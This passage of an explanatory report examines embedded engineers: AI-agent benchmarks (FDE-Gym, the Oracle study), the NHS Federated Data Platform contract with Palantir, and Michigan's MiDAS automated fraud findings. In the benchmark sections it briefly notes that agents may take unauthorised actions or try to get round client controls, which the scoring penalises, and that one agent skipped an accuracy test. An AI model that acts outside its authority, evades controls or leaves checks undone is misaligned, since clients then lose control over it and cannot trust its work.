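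The score measures the client's business results on a scale where the unchanged system scores 0 and the experts' own solution scores 1. The researchers then subtract a penalty for the client's time taken up by messages, trial runs and waiting. Suppose the old system correctly attributes 40 hours of delay to the contractor, the experts' version attributes 90 and the agent's version attributes 75. The agent has achieved 35 of the experts' 50 hours of improvement, which gives it 0.70. If the penalty for its questions is 0.14, its final score is 0.56.

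The hours in that example are invented, but 0.70, 0.14 and 0.56 are the actual averages for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best mean score of the 13 model configurations. It scored at least 0.8, the standard for a successful project, on 14 of the 95 tasks. Some weaker models made the clients' systems worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 79 tasks, where it scored below zero.

Yang and colleagues also ran the 20 original tasks with different amounts of information in the sponsor's request.

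| What the request contains | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real problem, all the rules and the scoring | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| The real problem only | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| A vague version of the problem | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| The sponsor's original words, which may be misdirected | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Leaving out the rules lowered these three models' scores by an average of 0.28. Making the request vague and then possibly wrong lowered them by only another 0.04, although with so few tasks the true drop could be as large as 0.14. The researchers had expected misdirected requests to be the main difficulty. They attribute the small second drop to agents discovering what the sponsor really needs while looking for unstated rules.

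Yang and colleagues contrast this with XYEval, a set of tests in which a user asks about an attempted solution instead of the underlying problem. Success rates fell by as much as 46.7% in those tests. They suggest that their own agents coped better because they could consult documents, data and other staff that contradicted the sponsor. If they are right, this is a good argument for embedding engineers, as long as the engineers can talk to people other than the sponsor. At the benefits agency, those people would be the caseworkers, who would know about the badly worded question on the form.

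On 23 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained every key fact that the client's staff held, but its systems achieved at least 80% of the experts' improvement on only 10 of those tasks.

### Who decides what the sponsor needed

The researchers kept a task in FDE-Gym only if an agent that did exactly what the sponsor asked, and nothing more, could score no higher than 0.2. They made one exception, for a task in which the request was both correct and complete. The low score for obedience is therefore a design decision and doesn't measure how often real sponsors ask for the wrong thing. An agent that follows the request literally can fail even when the request identifies the right problem, because some requests leave out rules that determine the result.

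The benchmark also limits how far an agent can ignore the sponsor and still score well. An agent that takes an unauthorised action loses any credit for improving the business, and one that tries to get round the client's controls scores close to zero. In the drilling task, the agent has to persuade someone with the authority to approve the change. But the scoring formula has no term for whether the sponsor understood the new plan and agreed to it, which separates good advice from quietly replacing the sponsor's plan.

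The experts also chose the measure of success for each task. For the drilling company, they counted hours of delay correctly charged to the contractor and did not count the vice president's success story. That seems reasonable for a company losing money on disputed bills. The true measure is much harder to define for a public agency, where recovering money, preventing hardship and treating people equally can conflict.

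In the fraud example, the same engineering work can be judged excellent or terrible, depending on how the grader's author weighs missed frauds against wrongful flags. Suppose an agency goes from flagging nobody to using a threshold of 0.2, and the change is scored by FDE-Gym's method, with the best threshold as the reference solution. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the new system scores a perfect 1. If the two errors are equally bad, it scores −3.

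The scoring also suits businesses better than public agencies. Yang and colleagues treated referring every uncertain decision to a person as a shortcut, and they required such strategies to score no more than 0.8. A company that wants to automate its work would probably agree, but a benefits agency might want a person to review every uncertain case before it stops anyone's payments.

The scoring also penalizes agents for asking questions, although they aren't told this. GPT-6 Astra's systems achieved at least 0.8 of the experts' improvement on 36 tasks, but only 9 of those counted as successes after the penalty for using the client's time. The experts set these penalties by judgement rather than measurement. An engineer who sits next to the caseworkers can ask them questions in less time, and an agency may regard consulting its staff as part of doing the job properly.

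### From conversation to requirements to code

The Oracle study measures an earlier step, whether the engineer finds out what the client wants and writes it down. In its 450 simulated conversations, the opening requests left out 7,050 requirements that the client could have supplied. The agents' final documents correctly included 4,227 of them, or 60%.

| | Correct in the final document | Missing or wrong |
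|---|---|---|
| Customer stated it in the conversation | 3,248 | 874 |
| Customer did not state it | 979 | 1,949 |

The 874 losses are 21.2% of the requirements the customer disclosed. The row below shows 979 requirements that the agents got right without hearing them from the customer, presumably by inferring them or finding them in files. Good guesses are useful, but a sponsor who signs the document may not notice which requirements began that way. Only 46% of the requirements both came from the customer in conversation and reached the document intact.

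The best agents did much better than average. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7% of the missing requirements, while models with public weights recovered between 42% and 49%. A fuller opening request didn't reliably help. Of the 14 requirements that every version of the opening left out, the Claude models drew out 71% when the opening was vaguest but only 54% when it was most detailed. The other models drew out about 30% either way. A sponsor's specific request may therefore discourage some models from asking useful questions.

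These percentages are approximate because Liu and colleagues used a language model to label the results. A human reviewer checked 51 cases and agreed with the model about whether a requirement was in the final document in only 70.6% of them. In that small check, the automatic labels rated two weaker models too high and a stronger one too low, so the real difference between the weaker and stronger models may be larger.

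In the second half of the study, agents made eight attempts to build the database system, and two met all the customer's main targets. The human engineer's system also met them and was more accurate than either. Agents failed most often on the customer's own questions. One attempt scored 75.8% on the public Spider benchmark, far above the target, but 13 of its 100 queries for real users failed the database's checks, and the customer allowed only 10. Another passed the benchmark with 67.5%, but 23 of its queries for real users failed. A client that let the vendor test only on public data would have accepted both as accurate enough.

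A requirement can also change meaning after someone has written it down correctly. The customer's environment allowed 12 hours of computing time for training the model, and the plan for one attempt gave the final evaluation a separate budget. But the software that controlled access to the processors applied the 12-hour limit to both. The agent skipped one of the two accuracy tests because the evaluation needed roughly 50 minutes and only about 20 were left. When the researchers ran that test themselves, the system scored 15.9%, the lowest of the eight attempts. The customer had set no pass mark for the test, but its result was the one most likely to worry a client. Liu and colleagues recommend that people review both the requirements and the plan during the work.

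### Simulated clients and automated engineers

All of these agents worked for simulated clients. The Oracle customer was a language model, and FDE-Gym uses scripts for more than 130 staff members, some of whom are impatient, mistaken or away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people also change their minds and answer a different question from the one asked. Real sponsors may also have reasons for a request that nobody will put in writing, and real engineers may have sales targets.

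The settings are mostly corporate too. FDE-Gym's settings include banks, factories, hospitals and a water system, but no benefits agency, court or police force. Some of its tasks, such as screening job applicants, affect outsiders, but the headline score is the client's own measure of success. Liu and colleagues say that anyone applying their method more widely should consider whose requirements count and whether the finished system serves the people it affects.

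Neither benchmark can yet show how AI agents compare with human engineers in general. Yang and colleagues are still collecting results from people, and the Oracle study covers one engineer on one project. DeepLethe, the company behind FDE-Gym, also runs its training platform and leaderboard, so it has an interest in the benchmark's success, although it doesn't make any of the models.

Vendors are nonetheless interested in automating the role. According to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*, Google says that AI can do some of the engineers' work, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon spend billions on hiring them. The FDE-Gym results make Google's claim plausible for building a system when someone has already set out its rules, but less plausible for finding those rules.

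Automation could give clients more control over the objective. Yang and colleagues allowed each attempt at most $8 of model use, and GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts cost 24 cents on average. At similar prices, the benefits agency could commission one version of its fraud score trained on convictions and another trained on overpayments, then compare whom each one flags, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. An agent also leaves a transcript, while a human engineer might remember a conversation differently a year later, or have left. The Oracle researchers could find the exchange in which the customer declined to settle a question and trace the interim rule that was used instead of an answer.

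The agency would still need someone who could understand the transcript and the comparison. If it relied on the vendor's agent to interpret them too, it would know no more about its fraud score than the deputy director did.

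## Contracts and technical documents: the NHS Federated Data Platform

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a client of Palantir, and their dealings are unusually well documented. The Federated Data Platform (FDP) is software that connects data from an organisation's existing computer systems. Someone scheduling an operation can then see what the patient needs and which operating theatres are free without opening several programs. Each participating hospital trust has its own version, as does each integrated care board, which plans services for one area. NHS England, the national body, runs another version for national planning, as Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of Parliament.

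A consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS won the contract in November 2023. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the firm commitment was for only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then twice by one year.

The fullest insider account is *Inside FDP*, a Computer Weekly series by Tom Bartlett, who led the 150-person NHS England team that built the platform on Foundry, Palantir's commercial software. Bartlett, who left NHS England in March 2026, defends the project but admits several faults. He thinks £330 million "significantly understates" the true cost, because trusts also spend their own money adopting the platform. With 150 people on the project, the NHS had a much better chance of keeping control than the benefits agency with its one deputy director.

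### Pipelines, objects and actions

Data reaches the platform through pipelines. In the national version, NHS England grades the results as bronze (mostly raw), silver (documented and checked) or gold (combined from several sources). For hospital inpatients, one source is more reliable and another is faster, so the gold data uses the faster source for recent weeks and the more reliable one for everything older. This choice is unusually easy to inspect because NHS England recorded the rule and the reason for it in its *Specific Processing Instructions* to Palantir. An outsider can therefore work out that the newest national figures are probably the most likely to need correcting.

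Palantir calls the next layer the "ontology", by which it means the working layer of Foundry, where staff see and change data. In computer science, the word means a formal description of what exists in some field. Palantir's ontology consists of object types, such as a patient, a ward bed or a theatre session. Each object type holds the data, a definition of what the data means and a list of who may see or change it. Links connect the objects.

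Users change objects through actions. When a user cancels a theatre session, the linked waiting-list entry, surgeon's timetable and recovery bed all update at once. In many hospitals, such changes are still passed between systems overnight, so a manager may spend the afternoon planning around a cancelled session. Applications such as the theatre scheduler are screens built on these objects and actions.

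Palantir's design also includes a logic layer for rules and models, which might allocate theatre slots among surgeons or identify patients whose health is likely to get worse. Scores and thresholds like those in the benefits agency's fraud system would belong in this layer. Bartlett calls it "largely unexplored territory" in the NHS's current products. So for now, the platform's objectives depend less on any predictive model than on how people define the objects and which results they count.

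That could change quickly. Foundry now includes an "AI Forward Deployed Engineer", which turns a staff member's description of a task into a working application. At one event, clinical and operational staff built applications in two days. They understand their own work better than any visiting engineer, which is a strong argument for the tool, but each application they build with it also adds to what the NHS runs on Foundry.

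### Following the discharge tool

Patients who are well enough to leave hospital often wait for transport, medicines or care at home. The platform's discharge tool, OPTICA, is meant to shorten these waits. Coordinators used to track each patient's progress in a spreadsheet. In the kind of application Bartlett describes, they instead press buttons such as "confirm transport arranged" and "confirm pharmacy complete". Each press creates a record that no hospital system held before.

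The data fields are harder to trace because NHS England leaves them to a separate impact assessment for each national product, which must list the data that the product uses. None of the processing instructions, the contract summary or Bartlett's description of the tool includes a rule for whose discharge comes first. There may be no such rule, since a coordinator can look at the screen and decide whom to chase. Bartlett does imagine a rule that starts the process automatically once a patient meets the discharge criteria. Whoever wrote those criteria would decide when a patient is ready to go home, which is a medical question as well as a technical one.

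NHS England claimed that the platform cut long-stay discharge delays by 15%. It also cited a trust in north-east England where the average number of delay days fell by 37% among patients who had been in hospital for more than 21 days. The Health Foundation (2026), a health think tank, checked the claims by comparing trends at trusts that used OPTICA with trends at trusts that didn't. It found "no meaningful difference" in delays, as Childs (2026) reports in *Hospitals See 'No Notable Improvement' After Using Palantir Tool*, and sent its results to the statistics regulator.

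NHS England's analysis covered only long-stay patients, so both findings could be right. For example, a hospital might have 100 days of delay a month among long-stay patients and 300 among everyone else. If coordinators concentrated on the long-stay patients, those patients' delays might fall by 15%, to 85 days. If the other delays rose by 5%, to 315 days, the total would still be 400. NHS England would report a success, although an analyst who counted all patients would find no change. A hospital might reasonably put its longest-staying patients first, but somebody should make that choice openly.

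*NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) cites NHS figures that show the tool cutting delays by as much as 28%. But the Financial Times found irregularities in the discharge data of 42% of hospital trusts, according to *Data Showing Palantir's Positive Impact on NHS Riddled With Errors* (Carroll, 2026), and the statistics regulator opened an investigation. The Health Foundation's comparison is better evidence than one trust's before-and-after figures, because it allows for changes that affected every hospital. It still isn't conclusive, because errors in the data could hide a real improvement as easily as create a false one, and the trusts that adopted the tool may differ from those that didn't.

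### Operations, waiting lists and sign-ups

In the spring of 2026, Palantir and NHS England credited the platform with 100,000 extra operations. Squirrell (2026), of the campaign group Foxglove, complains that they gave little evidence for the figure and didn't show how much each trust had contributed. The figure comes from comparing each hospital before and after it adopted the theatre tool, with no allowance for anything else that changed. NHS England now concedes in its note on the method, which Foxglove quotes, that "we cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect". Adshead (2026) reports in *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* that about 30% of the hospitals using the scheduling tools were doing fewer procedures than before. The same reasoning would attribute those declines to the platform.

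The pilot at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, has the same weakness. A study published in March 2026 linked the theatre tool to better use of operating theatres at the trust's two hospitals from January 2022. Rhiannon Mihranian Osborne challenged the result a month later in The BMJ's *Palantir* (2026). The study's baseline ended in December 2021, at the height of the Omicron wave of Covid-19, when staff were off sick and hospitals were cancelling operations, so almost any hospital would have looked better afterwards.

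Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success 'flawed', finds analysis* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, called the article "technically accurate, engineered to mislead". He pointed out that the baseline was a 45-week trend, not a single bad month, and that the researchers had mentioned the Omicron problem themselves. He also objected that The BMJ had not clearly disclosed Osborne's long-standing ethical objection to Palantir.

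Readers deserved to know about Osborne's views, but those views don't affect the dates. A longer baseline helps, but a trend line that ends in a slump can still make an ordinary recovery look like an achievement. The most damaging evidence is that other trusts in the region declined and recovered in almost the same way, and that internal NHS data showed no meaningful difference between trusts that adopted the platform and those that didn't. The tool may still have helped, but the pilot doesn't show that it did.

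Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs at a hearing in June 2026 that many of the platform's measures simply track uptake or the length of the waiting list. The tools can shorten a list by removing people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. This is useful, but Hennessy noted that it doesn't necessarily mean the remaining patients get treatment any sooner. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from the hearing also shows how easily such figures can be misread. Two MPs cited 84% from that morning's Financial Times, but one took it as the fall in Chelsea and Westminster's outpatient waiting list, and the other as the trust's share of the whole platform's benefit.

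The contract's target was for uptake. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director responsible for the platform, told the committee that 100 acute trusts (those that run general hospitals) had to be using it by the end of the second year. The programme beat that target, with 117 out of 134 using it by the end of March 2026. Yet in November, 29 trusts listed as benefiting said they didn't use the platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*).

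A target for uptake rewards signing up hospitals, even those that already have something better. Leeds Teaching Hospitals told NHS England that some of the tools would make it "lose functionality rather than gain it", according to Democracy for Sale's *Palantir's NHS data platform rejected by most hospitals*. The health department paid the consultancy KPMG £8 million to promote adoption. National planning guidance said trusts should join, although Bhayat told MPs this was never an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted this distortion, but here the client's own officials set the easily measured target, so Palantir is not solely to blame.

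Hennessy's colleagues around the country report that the platform helps organisations that previously relied on spreadsheets and paper. Bhayat said that NHS England had used it to set up a meningitis B vaccination programme within weeks. NHS England is paying £700,000 for an independent evaluation by Imperial College London, which should give a better idea of the platform's overall effect, but the results aren't due until 2029.

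### Who controls the data and owns the model

On paper, the NHS is in charge. NHS England is the legal "controller" of the data in the national version, which means it decides what the data is for, and each trust or board controls the data in its own version. Palantir is a "processor" and may handle the data only as its client instructs. Palantir can't sell the data or use it to train an AI model.

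An episode in 2026 showed how much practice can differ from the paperwork. Engineers from Palantir and other companies had administrator access to an area that holds identifiable patient data before it enters the national version. The National Data Guardian, the watchdog for patient data, hadn't known. The MP Martin Wrigley told the committee that NHS England had stopped making engineers ask permission for each project. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, replied that the access had never changed. She said NHS England's impact assessment had mentioned NHS staff but should also have covered other authorised users and support staff. She added that access is logged and time-limited. Even if Gill is right, anyone who relied on the assessment would have been wrong about who could see patients' records.

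Ownership is divided similarly. NHS England owns whatever it commissions, including the Canonical Data Model, a shared set of definitions that lets every trust record things like dates and admissions in the same way. Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry. Wrigley, who has studied the contract, said the contract also assigns "know-how" entirely to Palantir, and that he had never seen such a clause before. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that Palantir will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and what they want from their data. Palantir's engineers can use this knowledge, which they gained on work the NHS paid for, with other clients.

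The campaign group medConfidential disputes that the NHS controls the data model. Its *Critical Intellectual Property of the NHS Canonical Data Model* compares two published versions of the model. The PDF for human readers never mentions Palantir. The technical file for software developers is titled "Palantir OpenAPI", directs requests to a server at a Palantir address, and mentions Palantir and Foundry more than 1,000 times each. The entry for a hospital admission is filed under an ontology with Palantir's name in it.

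This is good evidence that the published file describes the model as it runs inside Palantir's software, so a new supplier could not simply load the file and carry on. The same evidence is much weaker on ownership, because a file exported from a running system will normally contain that system's addresses, whoever owns the definitions. medConfidential also relies heavily on Bartlett's remark that a new supplier would have to reimplement the model, but Bartlett was talking about the work involved, not legal rights. Still, the group sensibly demands that Palantir certify that the model contains none of the company's intellectual property. Shadbolt, who does not campaign against the platform, advised MPs to seek the same assurance.

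In the final article of the series, Bartlett responds to Wrigley, who had told Parliament that the contract gave the NHS "no software, not one line". Bartlett calls this the most disingenuous claim in the debate. Trusts own their pipeline code, which they write in widely used languages such as Python and SQL, and the applications and reports they build. The NHS has released the data model under an open licence. If Palantir lost the contract, the NHS would have to replace Foundry and Palantir's own tools but would keep everything else, much as a company that gives up Excel still owns its spreadsheets.

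Bartlett is right about ownership, but acknowledges that it doesn't settle the question of lock-in. The code is portable in theory, but moving it would be a "monumental" task, because engineers would have to rebuild every pipeline, ontology setting and application on the new platform. Bartlett also argues that even if another platform used the same data model, an FDP application couldn't run on it, just as an iPhone app can't run on Android. So the NHS owns applications that it can't use without either Palantir or extensive rebuilding.

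### Could the NHS leave?

Hennessy thinks the risk of lock-in is greatest for organisations that had very little in place before. Greater Manchester built its own system from separate parts and can replace one without breaking the rest, while a trust that started from spreadsheets got everything from Palantir in one package. The hospitals that gain most from the platform may therefore be the least able to leave it. Hennessy wants NHS England to set common standards and let local organisations choose their own software.

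Bartlett argues for a single platform because common standards only let systems exchange data, while a shared platform would let a trust in Newcastle install a tool built by a trust in Dorset without rewriting anything. One group of two trusts already runs a single patient tracking list across both. Whether this justifies relying on one supplier depends on how often trusts will actually share tools and how much a monopoly supplier could later charge. Neither side has produced figures for either question.

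In 2017, the New York Police Department was replacing Palantir's software and wanted to move the analysis its staff had built up there into the new system. BuzzFeed News reported at the time that the two sides disputed whether Palantir had to provide that analysis in a form the new system could use. When a customer leaves a vendor, raw records are easier to recover than the connections people have drawn between them, which are worth more and are harder to separate from the software that stores them.

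The NHS has better protection than that on paper, since its contract lets it export data at any time and includes terms for moving services to another supplier. But every "confirm transport arranged" task exists only on the platform, along with its links to a patient, a ward and a bed. A sensible test would be to export one trust's discharge tool now and time how long another company takes to get it working. Gill reassured MPs that the government had already left Palantir on its Homes for Ukraine scheme. That shows an exit is possible, but replacing software in 139 trusts is a much bigger job than replacing it in a single scheme.

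Moving off Palantir's platform would also require skilled staff, and the NHS is losing them. NHS England lists its own engineers' skills among its safeguards against lock-in. Yet Bhayat admitted to MPs that cuts to NHS England and the local boards would leave fewer digital staff than before, and Hennessy said that the NHS already relies too heavily on its suppliers' skills. Even Bartlett, who believes there is no real alternative to Palantir at present, wants trusts to build their own Foundry expertise. That would make them less dependent on Palantir's engineers, but they would still depend on its software.

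Two parliamentary committees called for the contract to end. One of them, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the government in *Rewiring the state* (2026) as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology companies. In October the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

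James Frith, a health minister, told the Commons on 16 November 2026 that Palantir would keep the work for another two years. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. The search for a new contract will begin in the second half of 2027, should take 18 months and will favour open standards. Frith didn't say whether Palantir may bid. According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, the government's reason for the extension was continuity of care, and the new end date is in March 2029. Hegarty (2026), in Foxglove's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, welcomed the new process but objected that ministers could have ended the contract now.

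The timetable is tight. If the search starts in July 2027, it will finish in January 2029, about two months before the contract ends. If it starts in December, it will finish three months after the contract ends. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told the committee in June that switching suppliers can take one to three years, and that development on the old platform would have to stop while the new one caught up. The original contract has two more one-year options, and ministers may well need one. They may also have to choose the next supplier before Imperial College reports on whether the platform worked.

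### The argument over live data

Bartlett describes a disagreement that NHS England's summary of the contract does not mention. Foundry lets developers make a temporary branch of live data, try out a change on it and then merge the change back. Many NHS engineers had spent years using invented test data and separate systems for development, testing and real use, and working on real data "felt reckless" to them. Foundry can keep the stages separate too, but Palantir's engineers discouraged it because it slowed development. Some teams compromised by branching test data, which gave them the extra work without the benefit of realistic cases. Bartlett writes that for a while nobody followed either method cleanly.

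The disagreement mattered because how a team tests its changes affects how many mistakes reach a hospital ward. NHS England presumably had the formal authority to insist on separate systems, but Palantir's engineers knew Foundry better, and their advice was clearly influential. It would be too simple to say that the vendor overruled the client, because the client's own staff were divided. The national FDP team also liked working on live data because it was fast. Judging how much Palantir's advice changed anyone's mind would require the meeting notes or several more memoirs like Bartlett's.

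The same uncertainty applies to the data model. Layla Moran, who chairs the health committee, asked Shadbolt whether the NHS had told Palantir what to build or Palantir had arrived with a solution. He answered that much of the medical knowledge will have come from NHS staff, while Palantir's engineers worked to fit it into the company's own format. The contract specifies who owns the resulting definition of a hospital admission but doesn't identify who chose it.

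## Court records and public inquiries into failed systems

A lawsuit can sometimes show who made a choice when the contract doesn't, because lawyers can demand emails and computer logs and question people under oath about who wrote a rule. An unusually full record comes from Michigan, where an unemployment system called MiDAS produced tens of thousands of fraud findings that the state later withdrew.

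Court records can show in detail how one project went wrong, although most of the witnesses had reason to blame someone else. They are also a skewed sample. People sue when a system hurts them, so no case follows if an embedded engineer talks an agency out of a bad rule. Many failures never reach a judge either, because the victims have no lawyer or legal claim, and a settlement can end a case before anyone establishes the facts. The records therefore can't show how often such projects fail, or whether vendor staff make failure more likely.

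### What Michigan ordered

Much of this account comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that summarises the contracts and testimony. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, helped Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency write its request for proposals, which specifies what bidders are to build. From about February 2010, CSG also ran the project management office. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its off-the-shelf product, GenTax, and train the agency's staff. The plaintiffs also sued SAS, an analytics company, according to the same court's 2018 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. SAS was no longer a defendant by December 2020, and the later rulings contain little about its work.

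The people from CSG and FAST were effectively embedded with the state. According to the district court in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), they worked alongside state employees and used state email addresses. Clayton Tierney, the official who led the project, was their "dotted line supervisor", meaning they answered to him as well as to their own employers.

The state asked for the system's worst feature before FAST, the company that built the system, had signed a contract. The state's request for proposals required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as the district court noted in March 2021 in a second ruling titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The software also had to issue decisions from existing information when someone didn't answer a questionnaire. The state relied on CSG's expertise to write the request. FAST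 later argued that the agency had treated a failure to respond as fraud even before hiring the company.

| Choice | Who made it, according to the court record |
|---|---|
| Decide cases without staff | The state, in a request that CSG helped to write |
| Fraud rules, or "logic trees" | The agency wrote them and FAST coded them |
| Spread income evenly over a quarter | CSG recommended it and the agency adopted it |
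| Wording of the fraud questionnaire | An agency team, with witnesses disagreeing about FAST's part |
| Final approval of forms and changes | The agency's director |

CSG recommended both harsh measures and safeguards. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff thought fraud findings were too punitive, and to offer fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. It also wanted the form to say clearly that it concerned fraud, and to state the evidence and the possible penalty. It recommended that a human examiner review each decision the computer proposed. The agency adopted income spreading but left out the clearer wording and let the computer issue decisions on its own.

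That selection suggests the agency took the advice it wanted, which counts against the idea that consultants were running its policy. CSG's position was inconsistent, though, since it had helped write a request for decisions made without staff. Even the review it proposed favoured the computer, because an examiner who disagreed with the recommended decision would need a manager's approval to change it.

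The agency also ignored internal advice. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees, though it is unclear which director he told. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, when most of the system was in place, testified that "it did what we thought it was to do". Unlike the deputy director who approved a "fraud risk score" without knowing what it measured, Michigan's officials knew that the system made fraud findings automatically, and Moffett-Massey defended the practice when federal regulators challenged it.

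The evidence about the questionnaire is much less clear. Tierney testified that FAST employees helped draft its language, while Moffett-Massey and another manager testified that no vendor employee did. FAST's contract made it responsible for the templates, which might mean the layout, the wording or both. Because everyone worked in the same rooms and used the same email system, an outsider can't easily tell who wrote a given sentence.

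### How silence became fraud

A dissenting judge reproduced the questionnaire in the federal appeals court's June 2023 ruling, also called *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The form never used the word "fraud". One question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but answering "No" had no effect on the outcome, which depended on a second question about why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits.

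| Reply | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Found fraud |
| Someone else had filed the claim or reported for the person | Found fraud |
| No reply by the deadline | Found fraud |
| The person had misunderstood the rules, reported net pay, not yet received the pay, or thought the employer would report it | Demanded repayment, without a fraud finding |
| "Other" | Took the case out of the automatic process |

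Fraud requires intent, which the system could not measure. Its logic trees used a multiple-choice answer or a missed deadline as a stand-in for intent, much as the engineer at the imaginary benefits agency used recovered overpayments as a stand-in for fraud. Most of the automatic findings came from missed deadlines. MiDAS searched back through six years of claims and wrote to people at the address it had on file, so many of those who "failed to respond" had moved or stopped checking their online account. Anyone found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest at 1% a month.

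MiDAS also generated many of the suspicions. It divided a person's pay for a quarter by 13 and treated the result as earnings in every week of the quarter, so people who found work partway through could appear to have hidden income while claiming benefits. In the dissenting judge's example, a woman collects benefits in January and then earns $1,300 at a new job in March. The formula gives her earnings of $100 a week from the start of January, including the weeks when she was collecting benefits.

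Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice saying that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $362 for each of those weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824.

CSG had recommended averaging only as a fallback, for cases where the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. According to the dissenting judge, MiDAS used averaging at the start, to choose whom to investigate. That change did more damage than the original advice, and it is unclear who made it. A rough average may be tolerable for estimating a debt after somebody has tried to get the real figures, but it is a poor reason to suspect anyone. Moving a formula from one step to another can also look purely technical, which makes it easy to approve without discussion.

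### The error rates

People often confuse the published error rates, which come from separate reviews of different groups of cases. The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) is the state audit, and The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program* reports the audit's results for appeals. The well-known 93% figure comes from a later state review, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, although the dissenting judge attributed it to the auditor. The last two rows come from the completed review, which SBAM, a small-business association, summarised.

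| Review | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State audit, February 2016 | Fraud findings that people appealed | 8% upheld, 64% reversed or dismissed, 22% sent back to the agency |
| First state review, by January 2017 | 22,427 automatic findings | 93% overturned |
| Completed review, August 2017 | 40,195 automatic findings | 85% overturned |
| Completed review, August 2017 | 22,589 cases that the computer started and an investigator handled | 44% overturned |

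If the first review's cases were all among the 40,195, the agency overturned about 74% of the rest. The first batch was therefore probably worse than average, and 85% is the better figure for automatic findings. The appeals figures are even less representative because they leave out everyone who never saw the notice. People who saw it had trouble getting help. The dissenting judge reports that the agency left over 90% of calls to the number on its letters unanswered. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

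The 44% reversal rate is reason to doubt that a human reviewer is enough. The agency's staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, so they could reach the same wrong answer by hand. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a similar rate, about 47.5%, partway through the review of these cases. Investigators may still have prevented many errors, but it is hard to say how many because the cases that reached them may have been different from the start.

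Altogether the state reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and overturned 43,928 of them, which shows that it could not defend most of its accusations. In August 2017 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* put the refunds at more than $20.8 million. A reversal doesn't prove that someone reported everything correctly. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

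The agency had a financial reason to tolerate harsh rules. Its operating fund grew by $152 million while MiDAS was in use, according to the dissenting judge, though some of that money may have come from other sources. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and federal regulators found three months later that its practices had broken the law. In 2017 the agency settled a separate federal lawsuit by agreeing to review every computer-generated fraud case and to end income spreading, as Bridge Michigan reported.

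### Who answered, and who paid

The largest payment came from the state. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), recipients of unemployment benefits argued that the agency had taken their money without due process (fair procedures such as proper notice and a hearing). The court ruled 4–3 in their favour, and Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes" (Associated Press, 2022). The court also held that governmental immunity does not block such claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

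That decision allowed the case to proceed but did not find the agency liable. Three months later, the state settled for $20 million, and lawmakers set the money aside (Associated Press, *Michigan to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud*). The Michigan Attorney General announced final approval of the settlement in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people were due to share the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), which would have been roughly $6,700 each if divided equally, before any legal fees.

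In the *Cahoo* lawsuit, which began in March 2017, the plaintiffs sued 19 individual members of the agency's staff and three vendors. They hoped to represent everyone whom MiDAS had wrongly accused, but the district court refused in December 2020 because it would have had to determine for each person whether they had received a notice. The vendors therefore faced claims from a handful of people instead of thousands.

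FAST and CSG argued that the policies were the state's and that they had only carried out its instructions. In March 2021 the district court declined to dismiss the claims against them. It compared CSG to a probation department that had recommended a religious alcohol-treatment programme to a sentencing judge. An earlier court had held the department responsible even though the judge made the decision, because it was a "natural consequence" that a judge would accept a neutral adviser's recommendation without investigating it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the adviser had real authority. The court reached a similar conclusion by asking what harm the adviser could have foreseen.

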